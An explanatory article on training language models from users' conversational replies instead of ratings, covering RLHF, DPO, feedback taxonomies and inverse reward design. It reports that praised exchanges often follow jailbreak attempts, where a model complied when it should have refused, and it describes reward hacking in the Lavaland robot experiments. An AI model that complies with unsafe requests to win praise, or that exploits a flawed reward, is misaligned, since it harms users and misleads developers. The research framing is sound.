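# Learning User Preferences from Conversation Instead of Ratings

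## Two ways a model can learn what a user wants

A language model is a program that writes text by predicting, fragment by fragment, what is likely to come next. It is first trained on a very large body of existing writing, which makes it good at continuing a text, but doing what a particular person asked is a different skill. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) makes this distinction and introduces InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that came shortly before ChatGPT. To close this gap, developers train the model further, which requires evidence about what people want.

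A model can learn what a user wants from explicit ratings or from the user's reply, the next message after a response. An explicit rating is a judgment of an output that someone gives on request, such as a thumbs up, a score, or a choice between two responses. Some replies contain conversational feedback, a part that indicates how good the preceding response was, such as a correction, a complaint, or thanks. Developers have mostly trained on ratings. Replies are far more numerous, but according to *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026), developers typically discard them.

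Suppose a user uploads a long report and asks for a summary. The model returns eight paragraphs, and the user replies, "Shorter, and keep the figures."

### What each record contains

Suppose the user had clicked thumbs down instead. Lambert's *On "Preferences" and Preference Data* describes that click as a single bit. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says a thumbs down "usually means something went wrong", but the click doesn't show whether the problem was the length, the tone, or a number in paragraph six. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* says the company stores the entire related conversation with each thumbs up or down, and removes the link to the user's ID before using the feedback. A developer could therefore read the eight paragraphs and guess that length was the problem, but the guess would be based on the text rather than the click.

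Now suppose the product had shown two summaries, one of eight paragraphs and one of three, and the user had picked the short one. That choice gives more information than the thumbs down because it identifies a better response as well as a worse one. But the summaries also differ in wording, emphasis, and which findings they put first, so the click doesn't show whether length was the reason. The user can also choose only between the summaries shown, so if both had been eight paragraphs long, the click could not have expressed a preference for brevity. Some interfaces ask how much better one response is. Lambert gives the example of an eight-point scale from Anthropic's early work, which has no option for a tie, so a person who finds both responses equally poor must still favor one. Most developers then reduce the answer to "chosen" and "rejected" before training.

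In the reply, the user says what to change and what to leave alone. "Keep the figures" is easy to overlook, but it approves one part of a response that the user was otherwise sending back, which neither click can record. However, the user doesn't say how short the new version should be, and "figures" could mean the numbers or the charts. The user may not even have been dissatisfied; perhaps the long version was fine to read and they now want something to forward to a colleague. Many replies also contain no feedback. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, had a language model sort the user messages in WildChat, a public collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations, and it classed 26.51% of them as renewed attempts at a request with some feedback included.

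### How a rating changes a model

To use a click to change the model, researchers assume that each response has a latent reward, written $r^*(x,y)$, which is how much a person values response $y$ to prompt $x$. The language model is called the policy, written $\pi(y \mid x)$, when it is treated as a rule that gives the probability of each possible response to a prompt. Training aims to make the policy give more probability to responses with a high latent reward. Nobody can observe that reward, so developers usually train a second model, the reward model, to score responses as a person would. The standard data for this are preference pairs, each of which contains two responses to the same prompt, with one marked as better.

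What links the pair to the hidden reward is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for turning paired comparisons into scores:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-(r_A - r_B))}$$

Suppose the three-paragraph summary is worth 2 to the user and the eight-paragraph one is worth 1. The gap is 1, and the formula gives a probability of about 0.73 that the user picks the short summary. With no gap, the user is equally likely to pick either one, and with a gap of 3, the user picks the better summary about 95% of the time. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compares this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference in points between two players predicts how often one beats the other.

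Under the formula, people make mistakes, but these become vanishingly rare as the gap grows. Christiano and colleagues, who trained simulated robots and Atari players from people's choices between video clips one or two seconds long, doubted that real people are so reliable. They assumed that a person answers at random 10% of the time, however obvious the choice. Under that assumption, a gap of 1 gives a probability of about 0.71 instead of 0.73, and the probability can't exceed 0.95 at any gap.

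Developers fit a reward model by using the formula to infer scores from people's choices. For each preference pair, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model's current scores assign to the person's actual choice. The penalty is 0.31 if the model scores the chosen summary one point above the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores the chosen summary one point below. Training adjusts the scores to minimize the total penalty over all the pairs.

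The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so scores of 7 and 6 predict the same choices as scores of 2 and 1. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) states the general rule that adding to the reward any amount that depends only on the prompt does not change the predicted choices. Preference pairs can therefore establish that one summary is better than another without establishing that either is good. A thumbs down does provide evidence about quality, because it marks a single response as falling short. But the formula compares two responses, so it cannot use a thumbs down as it stands. Lambert notes a separate training method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, for such one-bit labels.

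Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, puts the fitted reward model to work. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote example answers for the model to imitate. The contractors then ranked between four and nine model responses to each prompt, and a ranking of nine yields 36 preference pairs. After fitting a reward model to those pairs, the researchers let the policy write fresh responses, scored each with the reward model, and used a reinforcement learning algorithm to make high-scoring responses more likely. What the policy maximises in this last step is

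$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the policy before this step, KL measures how far the new policy has moved from it, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. The price matters because the reward model is only trustworthy on text resembling what its raters saw. The results were large. Labelers preferred the biggest InstructGPT model to GPT-3, the model it started from, 85% of the time, and they preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the original with 175 billion.

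Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, reaches the same objective without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the known solution to the maximisation above, in which the best policy multiplies the old probability of each response by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

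The rescaling factor $Z(x)$ is awkward to compute because it is a sum over every possible response. But it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one response's reward is subtracted from another's, and Bradley-Terry needs only that difference. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.5 and training has doubled the probability of the short summary and halved that of the long one. The implied reward gap is 0.5 × log 4, or 0.69, and the implied probability that the user prefers the short one is two in three. DPO adjusts the policy directly to make the recorded choices more probable, with the largest updates for pairs whose implied rewards are currently in the wrong order.

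Neither method depends on where a preference pair came from. Jin and colleagues make pairs from users' replies. They have a model rewrite the unsatisfactory response based on the user's reply, then mark the rewrite as better than the original. A reply such as "Shorter, and keep the figures" can therefore be used in the same training as a click, although the user never saw or chose the rewrite.

### Where an inferred preference can be kept

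Where a system stores what it infers about a user determines whom the inference affects and for how long. *AI Meets Brain* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of memory in AI systems, distinguishes the context window (the text a model can take in at once), external storage, and the model's parameters. For preferences, these correspond to the current conversation, a stored persona, and the weights.

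The model can adapt within the current conversation without training. It reads the user's reply before it writes again, so the next summary is shorter. In a new conversation, the text it reads no longer includes that reply.

A persona is a written summary of one user's preferences, drawn from their past conversations. For example, one might read "likes short summaries that retain the numbers". ChatGPT builds something similar. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a background process that goes through many past chats and picks up preferences users mentioned in passing, even if they never asked ChatGPT to remember them. Users can read and correct a summary of what it picked up, and OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists the controls for deleting it.

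That openness is an advantage, but the model still has to retrieve a stored preference at the right moment. In the tests of *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026), a benchmark for personal assistants, common memory systems retrieved the topics of earlier sessions but not what users had said about how they wanted to be treated. Three of those systems scored about 50% at selecting such preferences, no better than having no memory. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *BenchPreS*, found that models also apply stored preferences in messages to third parties where they do not belong, and that the models that follow preferences most faithfully do this more. For example, a person who likes terse summaries may still want a full and courteous letter to the tax office.

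To keep the preference in the weights, developers train the model with RLHF, DPO or another method. This changes the policy itself, usually for everyone who uses the model, so a sound inference about one person can become a poor one about the rest. When Jin and colleagues had a model infer the preferences of 5,000 WildChat users from their histories, it classified 36.0% as preferring concise responses and 49.9% as preferring expansive ones. Shortening every summary because of our user's reply would please the smaller group.

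However, the weights don't have to be the same for every user. In *Route to Remember*, Fang, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained a small add-on to the weights for each user. With the add-on and nothing about the user in the prompt, the model answered 59.9% of questions about that user's history correctly, compared with 47.8% for a system that retrieved stored text. But it lost older facts as new ones were added, and it tended to invent answers when no fact had been recorded. The questions were mostly about facts and events, so the results are only indirect evidence of how well an add-on would retain a preference for short answers.

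ChatGPT has one setting for memory, which shapes a user's own later chats, and a separate one, "Improve the model for everyone", which lets OpenAI use personal chats for training.

### The rater and the user

So far the person clicking has also been the person who wanted the summary, but in much of the work on RLHF they are different people. Christiano and colleagues gave contractors a one- or two-sentence description of each task and had them compare clips. The InstructGPT contractors judged responses to prompts that OpenAI's customers had written, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that a labeler who only reads the prompt may misunderstand what the user intended. A contractor comparing our two summaries would not know that the user has a meeting in ten minutes. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and they followed instructions written by the researchers,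 so their choices also partly reflect the researchers' preferences. Lambert considers it an open question whether labels from paid work transfer to end users at all.

Paid raters have some advantages over users. A user who asks for a summary of a report they haven't read would have trouble noticing a wrong figure in the summary. A paid rater who has the report open and instructions to check the summary against it could catch the error.

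Ratings can come from users as well as paid raters. OpenAI added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT users as a reward signal in an April 2025 update, which it withdrew within days. Paid raters can also write critiques in ordinary language. When Jin and colleagues contrast users' follow-up messages with annotators' labels, both the source and the form of the feedback differ, and either could explain any difference in the resulting models.

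A choice between responses and a comment in conversation are both evidence of what a user wants, but only under certain assumptions. Interpreting a choice with the Bradley-Terry formula assumes that a single number captures what a response is worth to a person, and that the difference between two such numbers determines how likely the person is to choose one over the other. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) traces the older assumptions behind this approach, including that preferences exist and can be measured, and points out that human preferences drift while the mathematics assumes a fixed reward. Learning from "Shorter, and keep the figures" assumes that the user was reacting to the summary rather than expressing a new need, and that the system understood "figures" correctly. Applying the lesson in later conversations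 also assumes that the user wants the same for other reports. Which record is better evidence depends on which of these assumptions hold.

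## What counts as feedback in a conversation

To learn from users' replies, a developer must first identify the ones that react to the model's response. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024) defines conversational feedback as a part of a user's message that refers to a part of the model's last response. It also requires the feedback to be visible in the wording, so that an annotator can mark the relevant words.

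The terminology is confusing. Don-Yehiya and colleagues call the cues explicit because they appear in the text. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, adopt the same categories but call them all "implicit feedback" because nobody asked the user for an evaluation.

Suppose a user receives an eight-paragraph summary of a report and then writes, "Draft an email to the board." This new request doesn't show whether the user was happy with the summary or gave up on it. A question like "Why did sales fall in March?" is harder to interpret. The summary may have left out an important explanation that was in the report, or the user may just be curious about a cause too minor to include. The wording is the same in both cases, so an annotator has to judge what a good summary would have contained.

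"Thanks, that's perfect" is positive, like a thumbs up, but the user volunteers it, and some people thank a chatbot out of habit. Behavioral traces such as reading time differ from both because the user isn't telling the model anything. Still, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) found in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* that mouse movements and gaze help to predict preferences.

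### Five kinds of feedback

Don-Yehiya and colleagues distinguish four negative kinds of feedback and one positive kind. To count them, one of the three researchers went through the first 300 multi-turn conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million conversations with 25 language models. The 223 conversations that were in English and not offensive contained 101 cases of feedback. The examples below continue the summary example.

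| Kind | What the user does | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | Repeats or rewords the request | "Summarize the report in a few lines." | 37 |
| Error with correction | Points out a mistake and explains it or how to fix it | "No, I wanted three paragraphs." | 18 |
| Error without correction | Points out a mistake and adds nothing | "That's wrong." | 13 |
| Asking for clarification | Asks for something the response should have contained | "Which year are these sales for?" | 24 |
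| Praise | Confirms that the response was good, or thanks the model | "Great, thanks." | 9 |

A model could learn much more from some kinds of feedback than from others. "That's wrong" expresses only disapproval, like a thumbs down. In a correction, the user also explains what to change, so "Shorter, and keep the figures" counts as a correction even though half of it is approval. Rephrasing is easy to miss because the user writes as if the conversation had just begun, and the dissatisfaction is visible only when the new request is compared with the earlier one. Asking for clarification is the mildest kind of negative feedback, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues take it as a sign that the response was heading in the right direction.

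They adapted the negative kinds of feedback from an earlier scheme for chatbot errors. They dropped its category for users who ignore a mistake and carry on, because such a message contains no feedback to mark. A second annotator relabeled 68 of the conversations. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when annotators always agree, was 0.65 for whether there was feedback. Where both annotators saw feedback, they chose the same kind 79% of the time.

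### Hard cases

Suppose a user who has just received a wedding toast replies, "Now make it funnier." If they had asked for a funny toast, this is a complaint. If they hadn't mentioned humor, they may have discovered the wish while reading a draft that did everything the prompt asked. Published labeling rules disagree about messages like this. The classifier instructions of Jin and colleagues give a similar request, to make a poem rhyme more, as an example of a renewed attempt with feedback. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), which simulates users of coding agents from recorded sessions, has a narrower category, pushback, which excludes the next step a user gives once the agent has finished the task. The toast would count as unsatisfactory under the first rule and as finished work under the second. It seems better to separate what the user wants from how good the first answer was, because the message is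 good evidence that this user would like a funnier toast but poor evidence that the first toast was a bad answer to the original prompt.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) describe the same problem in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, using the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and later says it should be vegan. In the taxonomy this is an error with a correction, even though a recipe with cheese was a reasonable answer. They had a language model decide whether each piece of negative feedback from real conversations should apply to everyone who asks the same question. It decided that 47.9% should, and a human reviewer judged 86.1% of a sample of 165 verdicts to be correct. So about half of the complaints concern what one person wanted, and belong in that person's persona rather than in the shared weights.

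Don-Yehiya and colleagues list "Are you sure?" as an example of a request for clarification. *SWE-WhatIf* classifies a question that doubts one of the agent's choices as a correction. Both categories count as negative feedback. But people who ask this often don't know whether the answer is wrong. A system that treated their doubt as proof of an error would mark correct answers as failures whenever users found them surprising.

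Liu and colleagues read the first half of one logged message, "Good answer could you please continue from 17 step", as praise and the second half as negative feedback. Their scheme allows only one label per message, and their rule for choosing it ranks only the negative kinds, because they assume praise and complaint never occur together. Only 5 of 443 messages fitted more than one kind, so this hardly affects the counts. It matters more for training, where a single label would either count the sixteen good steps as bad or leave out the missing ones.

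A change of topic contains no feedback under any of these rules, but it can still mislead a detector because dissatisfied users sometimes change the subject too. Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Beyond Fluent Responses*. A model had explained how to implement a search function, and the user's next message contained only a call to a different function. The user had not reported any dissatisfaction. GPT-5.1 classified the message correctly when shown it alone, but misclassified it as dissatisfied when also shown the model's response.

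### How often users give feedback

In Don-Yehiya and colleagues' sample, 77 of the 223 conversations, about a third, contained feedback. Liu and colleagues labeled every user message after the first in each of 109 conversations (75 from LMSYS-Chat-1M and 34 from WildChat), then dropped one LMSYS conversation because of a labeling error. According to them, people came to the LMSYS site mainly to evaluate models, and their conversations are shorter, with more edge cases and ill-defined tasks. WildChat users got free access to GPT models in exchange for their logs, and they used the models for everyday tasks with longer and more complex instructions. The table shows how many messages contained feedback at each point in the conversation.

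| User message | LMSYS-Chat-1M | WildChat |
|---|---|---|
| Second | 43 of 74 | 30 of 34 |
| Third | 26 of 32 | 24 of 30 |
| Fourth | 13 of 17 | 26 of 29 |
| Fifth or later | 24 of 25 | 85 of 86 |

The LMSYS column overstates how common feedback is, because Liu and colleagues reused the conversations in which Don-Yehiya and colleagues had already found feedback. The WildChat conversations were a random sample, but a small one, and the last row is based on at most 29 of them.

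Two of the researchers independently labeled about 54 conversations. Their kappa was 0.70 for feedback against no feedback, 0.74 when they also separated praise from complaint, and 0.60 for all six labels (the five kinds plus none). If both annotators marked 80% of messages as feedback, they would agree on 68% of messages by chance, and a kappa of 0.70 would mean they agreed on about 90%. Agreeing on whether a conversation succeeded is much harder. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), two researchers judged whether 300 WildChat conversations had completed the user's task. Their kappa was 0.25, mostly because they disagreed about conversations with no concrete task.

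Jin and colleagues used GPT-4o to sort the messages in multi-turn WildChat conversations and found much less feedback than Liu and colleagues did in their WildChat sample. Of the messages, 26.51% were renewed attempts with feedback, 4.77% repeated a request without adding feedback, 1.25% were praise, 40.40% were new requests and 27.07% were opening requests. Opening requests have no response to react to, so it is fairer to leave them out. Renewed attempts with feedback then make up 36% of follow-up messages, and praise 1.7%. Adding plain repetitions, which the taxonomy counts as rephrasing, brings the total to only 45%, compared with 92% (165 of 179) in Liu and colleagues' sample.

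I think most of this gap comes from how each group defined feedback. Both groups studied WildChat, so the dataset doesn't explain it, and the gap looks too wide to be chance variation in a small sample.

Jin and colleagues' classifier compared each message with the user's first request but not with the model's response, so it could detect whether the task had changed but not whether the response had left something out. It also counted heavily reworked requests as new, which hides some complaints. It probably also mislabeled some follow-up questions as feedback. In one published example of feedback, a user asked what wearing a hood means in a fictional world, then asked how its different social classes see the practice, which looks like ordinary curiosity. Jin and colleagues report no human check of the labels.

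The two analyses agree more closely on long conversations. After the fifth turn, Jin and colleagues class 83.15% of user messages as renewed attempts with feedback. They also note that users often leave once they are satisfied, so the conversations that continue are disproportionately ones where something still needs fixing. The figure therefore doesn't show that any one user becomes more critical with each message.

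Feedback may also have become more common as models improved. In 100 conversations with a chatbot from 2019, annotators had marked 48 errors but only 11 cases of negative feedback, less than half the rate Don-Yehiya and colleagues found in LMSYS-Chat-1M. They suggest people now expect more of models and talk to them more naturally.

Estimates of how often programmers give feedback in their messages to coding assistants range from about 8% to 50%, depending partly on what counts as feedback. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) measured the tone of messages that 372 developers sent to a coding assistant inside Google. About 7% were negative and 1% positive, while developers clicked thumbs up or down on only 0.6% of turns. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) counted corrections, rejections and failure reports in open-source developers' sessions with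 Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Users pushed back after about 46% of prompts, or 50% with interruptions included. A count based on tone would miss a calmly worded failure report such as "the test still fails." The definition explains only part of the difference, because the tools also did different work and developers who publish their logs may be an unusual group.

### How well models detect feedback

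A million conversations are too many for people to read, so a language model has to find the feedback. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used Mixtral, an open model, which marked 134 passages as feedback in their hand-labeled conversations. Of these, 58 matched the human annotations, giving a precision of 43% (the share of marked passages that were right) and a recall of 58% (the share of true cases that the model found). Mixtral assigned the right kind of feedback to 38 of those 58, though it never confused praise with complaint.

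Some of the false alarms are debatable. One user said they wanted to know how the model worked, got a general answer, and asked, "Can I make you on my own computer?" Mixtral marked this as a request for clarification, but the human annotator had marked it as a new request. Including the categories in the instructions clearly helped. When told only to look for signs of satisfaction or dissatisfaction, the model marked 693 passages, and none of them matched the annotations. Across all of LMSYS-Chat-1M, the instructions with categories yielded 173,859 pieces of feedback, about 15 negative for every positive. The researchers then used some of this feedback for training.

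Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini new instructions and worked examples, then tested whether it could tell feedback from no feedback. On sparse annotation, which uses short extracts that end in a message with feedback, its accuracy was 81.1%, with 100% precision and 69.2% recall. The perfect precision means little, because such extracts offer few chances for a false alarm. Dense annotation, which labels every message of a whole conversation, is closer to what a developer would face. On this task, accuracy fell to 41.6%, precision to 61.1% and recall to 35.9%, so the model missed nearly two thirds of the feedback.

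The dense results are not quite consistent. GPT-4o-mini was 55.4% accurate at separating praise, complaint and no feedback, which is higher than its accuracy on the easier two-way question of whether a message contained feedback at all. Merging praise with complaint can only turn wrong answers into right ones, so this should be impossible on the same messages. The published breakdowns also imply that about two thirds of the messages contained feedback in the two-way test, but only about a quarter in the three-way test. The exact scores are therefore hard to trust, although both suggest that the detector is unreliable.

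Newer models have not solved the problem, judging by a harder test from Saito and colleagues. They used 107 ChatGPT conversations in which users had marked the responses that dissatisfied them, and tested whether a detector could identify those responses from the user's next message. Of 824 messages, 17.8% followed such a response, so random guessing would score 17.8% on their metric, which is roughly precision averaged over all levels of recall. GPT-5.1 scored about 26% from the user's message alone, and the best detector, a small model trained for the task, scored about 33%.

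In one of these conversations, a user asked for an Instagram bio for a watch shop, received one, and replied "SHORTER". The user had reported being dissatisfied, but the reply alone doesn't show that. Some detectors that look for unusual messages did much better when they also saw the user's previous message, perhaps because a sudden change in style is informative. One detector's score rose from 20.0% to 32.8%. These low scores also matter for interpreting the kappa of 0.70, because two readers can agree on what a message looks like without knowing what its writer felt.

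Tone is easier to detect. In a sample of 50 messages per category, Nam and colleagues' automatic labels matched human labels for 75% of messages, and for 85% of negative ones. The researchers first had to remove pasted error messages, which the model often mistook for complaints. Models seem to have the opposite bias when they judge whole conversations. In preliminary tests for *Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding* (2025), language models tended to overestimate how satisfied users were.

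### What users praise

Even when praise is detected correctly, it can be a misleading sign of a good response. Liu and colleagues collected 1,000 prompts that drew praise, 1,000 that drew complaints and 1,000 random ones from each of the two datasets, and scored their toxicity with Perspective API. In both datasets, the prompts that drew praise were slightly more toxic than the rest. When the researchers read through examples, they found that users tend to praise a model for going along with requests it should have refused.

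Many of the praised exchanges in LMSYS-Chat-1M were attempts at jailbreaking, or talking a model out of its safety rules, and the users praised the model to coax it further. Such praise gives a developer little information about the quality of the response. Prompts that drew praise in LMSYS-Chat-1M also scored lower on a scale that rewards specific and demanding prompts, averaging 0.18 against 0.31 for random ones. In WildChat they averaged 0.33, slightly above the random prompts, which may reflect users thanking the model for good work on a difficult task. Refusals made up less than 3% of responses in every group, so they explain few of the complaints.

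The toxicity scores are weaker evidence than the examples, because GPT-4o-mini selected the prompts that supposedly drew praise. On dense annotation, only 25.8% of the messages it marked as praise were praise. If its errors were random, the true difference in toxicity would be larger than the measured one. If it tends to misclassify certain messages as praise, such as eager encouragement in a role-play, part of the difference could come from those errors. Either way, a developer who rewards every response that drew thanks will sometimes reward a model for complying when it should have refused.

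## Inverse reward design: treating a stated goal as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the objective an engineer writes for a robot as evidence about what the engineer wants. It proposes that the robot interpret the objective in the setting the engineer had in mind. A developer who rewards every response that drew thanks is instead treating thanks as the goal itself.

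In the main example from "Inverse Reward Design", an engineer called Alice builds a robot that has to reach a target quickly and avoid grass where possible. She expects it to meet only lawns and dirt paths, so her objective doesn't mention lava, and a robot that follows it literally may drive through some. But on the terrain she expected, a heavy penalty for lava would not have changed the robot's behavior, so the omission is no evidence that lava is safe.

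Instructions to language models have similar gaps. A user who writes "keep summaries to three paragraphs" after a week of asking for summaries of ten-page reports probably wasn't thinking of a 300-page report.

### From a written objective to the goal behind it

In the reward design problem, Alice knows the true reward, $r^*$, and has a training world in mind, $\tilde M$. She also has a set of objectives she could write and an idea of how the robot would behave under each. She has to pick an objective, called the proxy reward, that makes the robot behave well in the training world, as judged by $r^*$. In the inverse problem, the robot is given the proxy and the training world and has to infer $r^*$.

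Researchers still work on the forward problem, which *RDA* (2026) defines as finding the reward function that makes a trained policy best match an instruction. This definition uses the instruction as the standard for judging the policy, whereas inverse reward design would treat even the instruction as only evidence of what the user wants.

To solve the inverse problem, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues need a model of how Alice picks a proxy. They describe each path $\xi$ by features $\phi(\xi)$, such as how many squares of grass it crosses, and assume that its reward is a weighted sum of these, $w^\top \phi(\xi)$. Suppose Alice writes a proxy with weights $\tilde w$. The robot then follows certain paths in the training world, and $\tilde\phi$ stands for their average features. By the true weights $w^*$, that behavior is worth $w^{*\top}\tilde\phi$. Alice can make mistakes, so the model says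 only that she is more likely to write a proxy the better the behavior it produces:

$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, w^{*\top}\tilde\phi\right)$$

The number $\beta$ measures how good Alice is at this. When it is zero, she writes objectives at random, and when it is large, she almost always writes the best one. The right-hand side depends on the proxy's weights only through the behavior they lead to in the training world.

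Bayes' rule turns this around and gives the probability of each candidate $w$ for the true weights:

$$P(w \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \propto \frac{\exp(\beta\, w^\top \tilde\phi)}{\tilde Z(w)}\,P(w), \qquad \tilde Z(w) = \int \exp(\beta\, w^\top \tilde\phi')\, d\tilde w'$$

Here $P(w)$ is the prior, the robot's belief before it sees the proxy, and $\tilde\phi'$ is the behavior that some other proxy $\tilde w'$ would have produced. The normalizing constant $\tilde Z(w)$ makes the probabilities of all the proxies Alice could have written add up to one. Without it, the robot would favor any weights that give every path a high reward, whatever Alice wrote.

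Unlike the rescaling factor in DPO, this constant depends on the candidate $w$, so it doesn't cancel. Computing it exactly would require working out how the robot would behave under every possible proxy, which means solving a separate planning problem for each one.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues try two ways around this. In the first, the robot samples a limited number of proxies, plans with each, and adds up the results. In the second, it sums over possible paths instead of proxies. The second method amounts to running Alice's proxy in the training world, treating the resulting behavior as if she had demonstrated it $\beta$ times, and inferring her goal from those demonstrations. The robot uses a larger $\beta$ when it assumes Alice is better at writing objectives.

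### The lava example in numbers

Suppose every step subtracts 1 from the reward. In the training world, the robot can reach the target by six steps on dirt or by a shortcut of four steps, two of them on grass. Alice can write one of two objectives, "penalize grass" or "ignore grass". Before reading her objective, the robot considers it equally likely that each square of grass subtracts 2 from Alice's true reward or subtracts nothing. Let $\beta$ be 1.

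Alice writes "penalize grass", which sends the robot along the dirt. If each square of grass lowers her reward by 2, the dirt path is worth −6 and the shortcut −8, so under the model, she has an 88% chance of writing this. If grass doesn't affect her reward, the shortcut is worth −4, and the chance is 12%. The robot's belief that she minds grass therefore rises from 50% to 88%.

Now suppose a lava square is worth −10, 0 or +10, each with a prior probability of one third. Neither training path crosses lava, so its value does not affect the worth of either path or what Alice would have written. The probability of each value therefore stays at one third.

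In a new world, the robot can take a four-step route with one step on lava or an eight-step route on dirt.

| Route | If lava is worth −10 | If lava is worth 0 | If lava is worth +10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, with lava | −14 | −4 | 6 |
| Long, on dirt | −8 | −8 | −8 |

A robot that takes its stated reward literally gives lava no weight and takes the short route. So does one that accounts for uncertainty but maximizes the average reward, because the average for the short route is still −4. Uncertainty changes the decision only if the robot is also averse to risk. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have it compare the worst cases, −14 for the short route and −8 for the long one, so it takes the long route. They acknowledge that it would also avoid the unfamiliar square if the square held a pot of gold.

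Worst-case planning also depends on which reference point counts as zero. If rewards are measured relative to the short route, that route is always worth 0 and the long one is worth 6, −4 or −14. The long route then has the worse worst case, so the robot drives through the lava even though its beliefs haven't changed. The researchers tried several reference points and got the best results by measuring rewards against the robot's typical behavior in the training world. In this example, that makes the robot avoid the lava again.

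### The Lavaland experiments

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in Lavaland, a simulated grid with target, dirt, grass and lava squares. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. They compared a literal robot with robots that paired one of the approximations with worst-case planning, measuring how often each touched lava.

In two simple versions, the robot had direct indicators of terrain. The first tested side effects by including lava, a type of square that Alice had never considered. The second tested reward hacking, where a robot earns reward in a way its designer didn't intend. Its two sensors agreed about every square in training, but at test time one read lava as grass and the other read it as the target. The literal robot used whichever sensor the proxy relied on, so it could make either mistake. With inverse reward design, the robot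 inferred that the training maps gave it no reason to prefer either sensor, so it headed for a target on which both agreed. It also avoided lava in the side-effects version.

The two harder versions had no lava indicator. The robot received 50 numbers for each square, and their distribution depended on the terrain. In one version, the researchers fitted the proxy directly to those numbers, and the results were much like those in the simple versions. In the other, they first trained a classifier to label each square as dirt, grass or target. Every method did worse there, partly because the classifier could easily label at least one lava square as a target.

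The researchers chose the proxy themselves instead of using real designers, drawing it at random in the simple versions and fixing its values in the harder ones. The experiments therefore show that the inference and the planner work together in small worlds, but they don't test whether people write objectives the way the model assumes. The method also needs a prior that includes something close to the true reward. If the robot had only the color of each square, a weighted sum of red, green and blue probably couldn't express "avoid lava".

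### Ratings and replies in one formula

A written objective is one of many things people do that reveal what they want. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, extended the idea to feedback in general. They treat any piece of feedback as a choice, and interpreting it takes two ingredients. The choice set $C$ contains everything the person could have done instead. The grounding $\psi$ links each option to the behavior it endorses, which is necessary because a reward applies to behavior and not to a sentence or a click. For a language model, the behavior is a response $y$, and the formula becomes

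$$P(c \mid r, C) = \frac{\exp\left(\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \psi(c)}[r(y)]\right)}{\sum_{c' \in C} \exp\left(\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \psi(c')}[r(y)]\right)}$$

The numerator is larger for options that lead to better responses, and the denominator compares them with everything else the person could have chosen. A person who chooses this way is Boltzmann-rational, and $\beta$ is their rationality parameter. Jeon and colleagues justify the formula by imagining someone who settles for a good enough option and on average falls short of the best by some amount. If we know only that shortfall, this formula gives the distribution that assumes nothing further. A larger shortfall means a smaller $\beta$.

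For a choice between two summaries, A and B, the choice set is what the user saw on the screen, and each option stands for itself. The formula reduces to

$$P(A \mid r) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, r(A))}{\exp(\beta\, r(A)) + \exp(\beta\, r(B))}$$

which is the Bradley-Terry formula with the gap multiplied by $\beta$.

For a reply $u$, the choice set is $U$, all the sentences the user might have written:

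$$P(u \mid r, U) = \frac{\exp\left(\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \psi(u)}[r(y)]\right)}{\sum_{u' \in U} \exp\left(\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \psi(u')}[r(y)]\right)}$$

Nobody displays $U$, so the developer has to guess it. The developer also has to guess the grounding $\psi(u)$, a distribution over the responses that would satisfy the sentence. The formula is otherwise the same. Because it accounts for what the user could have said instead, it matches a standard linguistic model of how speakers choose their words.

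Suppose the user could have written either "Shorter" or "Shorter, and keep the figures." A short summary might keep the numbers, the charts or neither. The user wants one of the first two, which is worth 2 to them, and the other short summaries are worth nothing. The system assigns an 80% probability to "figures" meaning numbers and 20% to it meaning charts. The longer reply then has an expected value of 1.6 to a user who wants numbers and 0.4 to one who wants charts, while "Shorter" alone has an expected value of 0.67 to either. With $\beta$ at 1, a user who wants numbers gives the longer reply with a probability of 72%, and one who wants charts does so with a probability of 43%. Seeing that reply therefore raises the system's belief that the user wants numbers from 50% to 62%. If the user meant charts, the grounding alone has moved the system the wrong way, an error that can't arise when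 the user clicks on one of two summaries.

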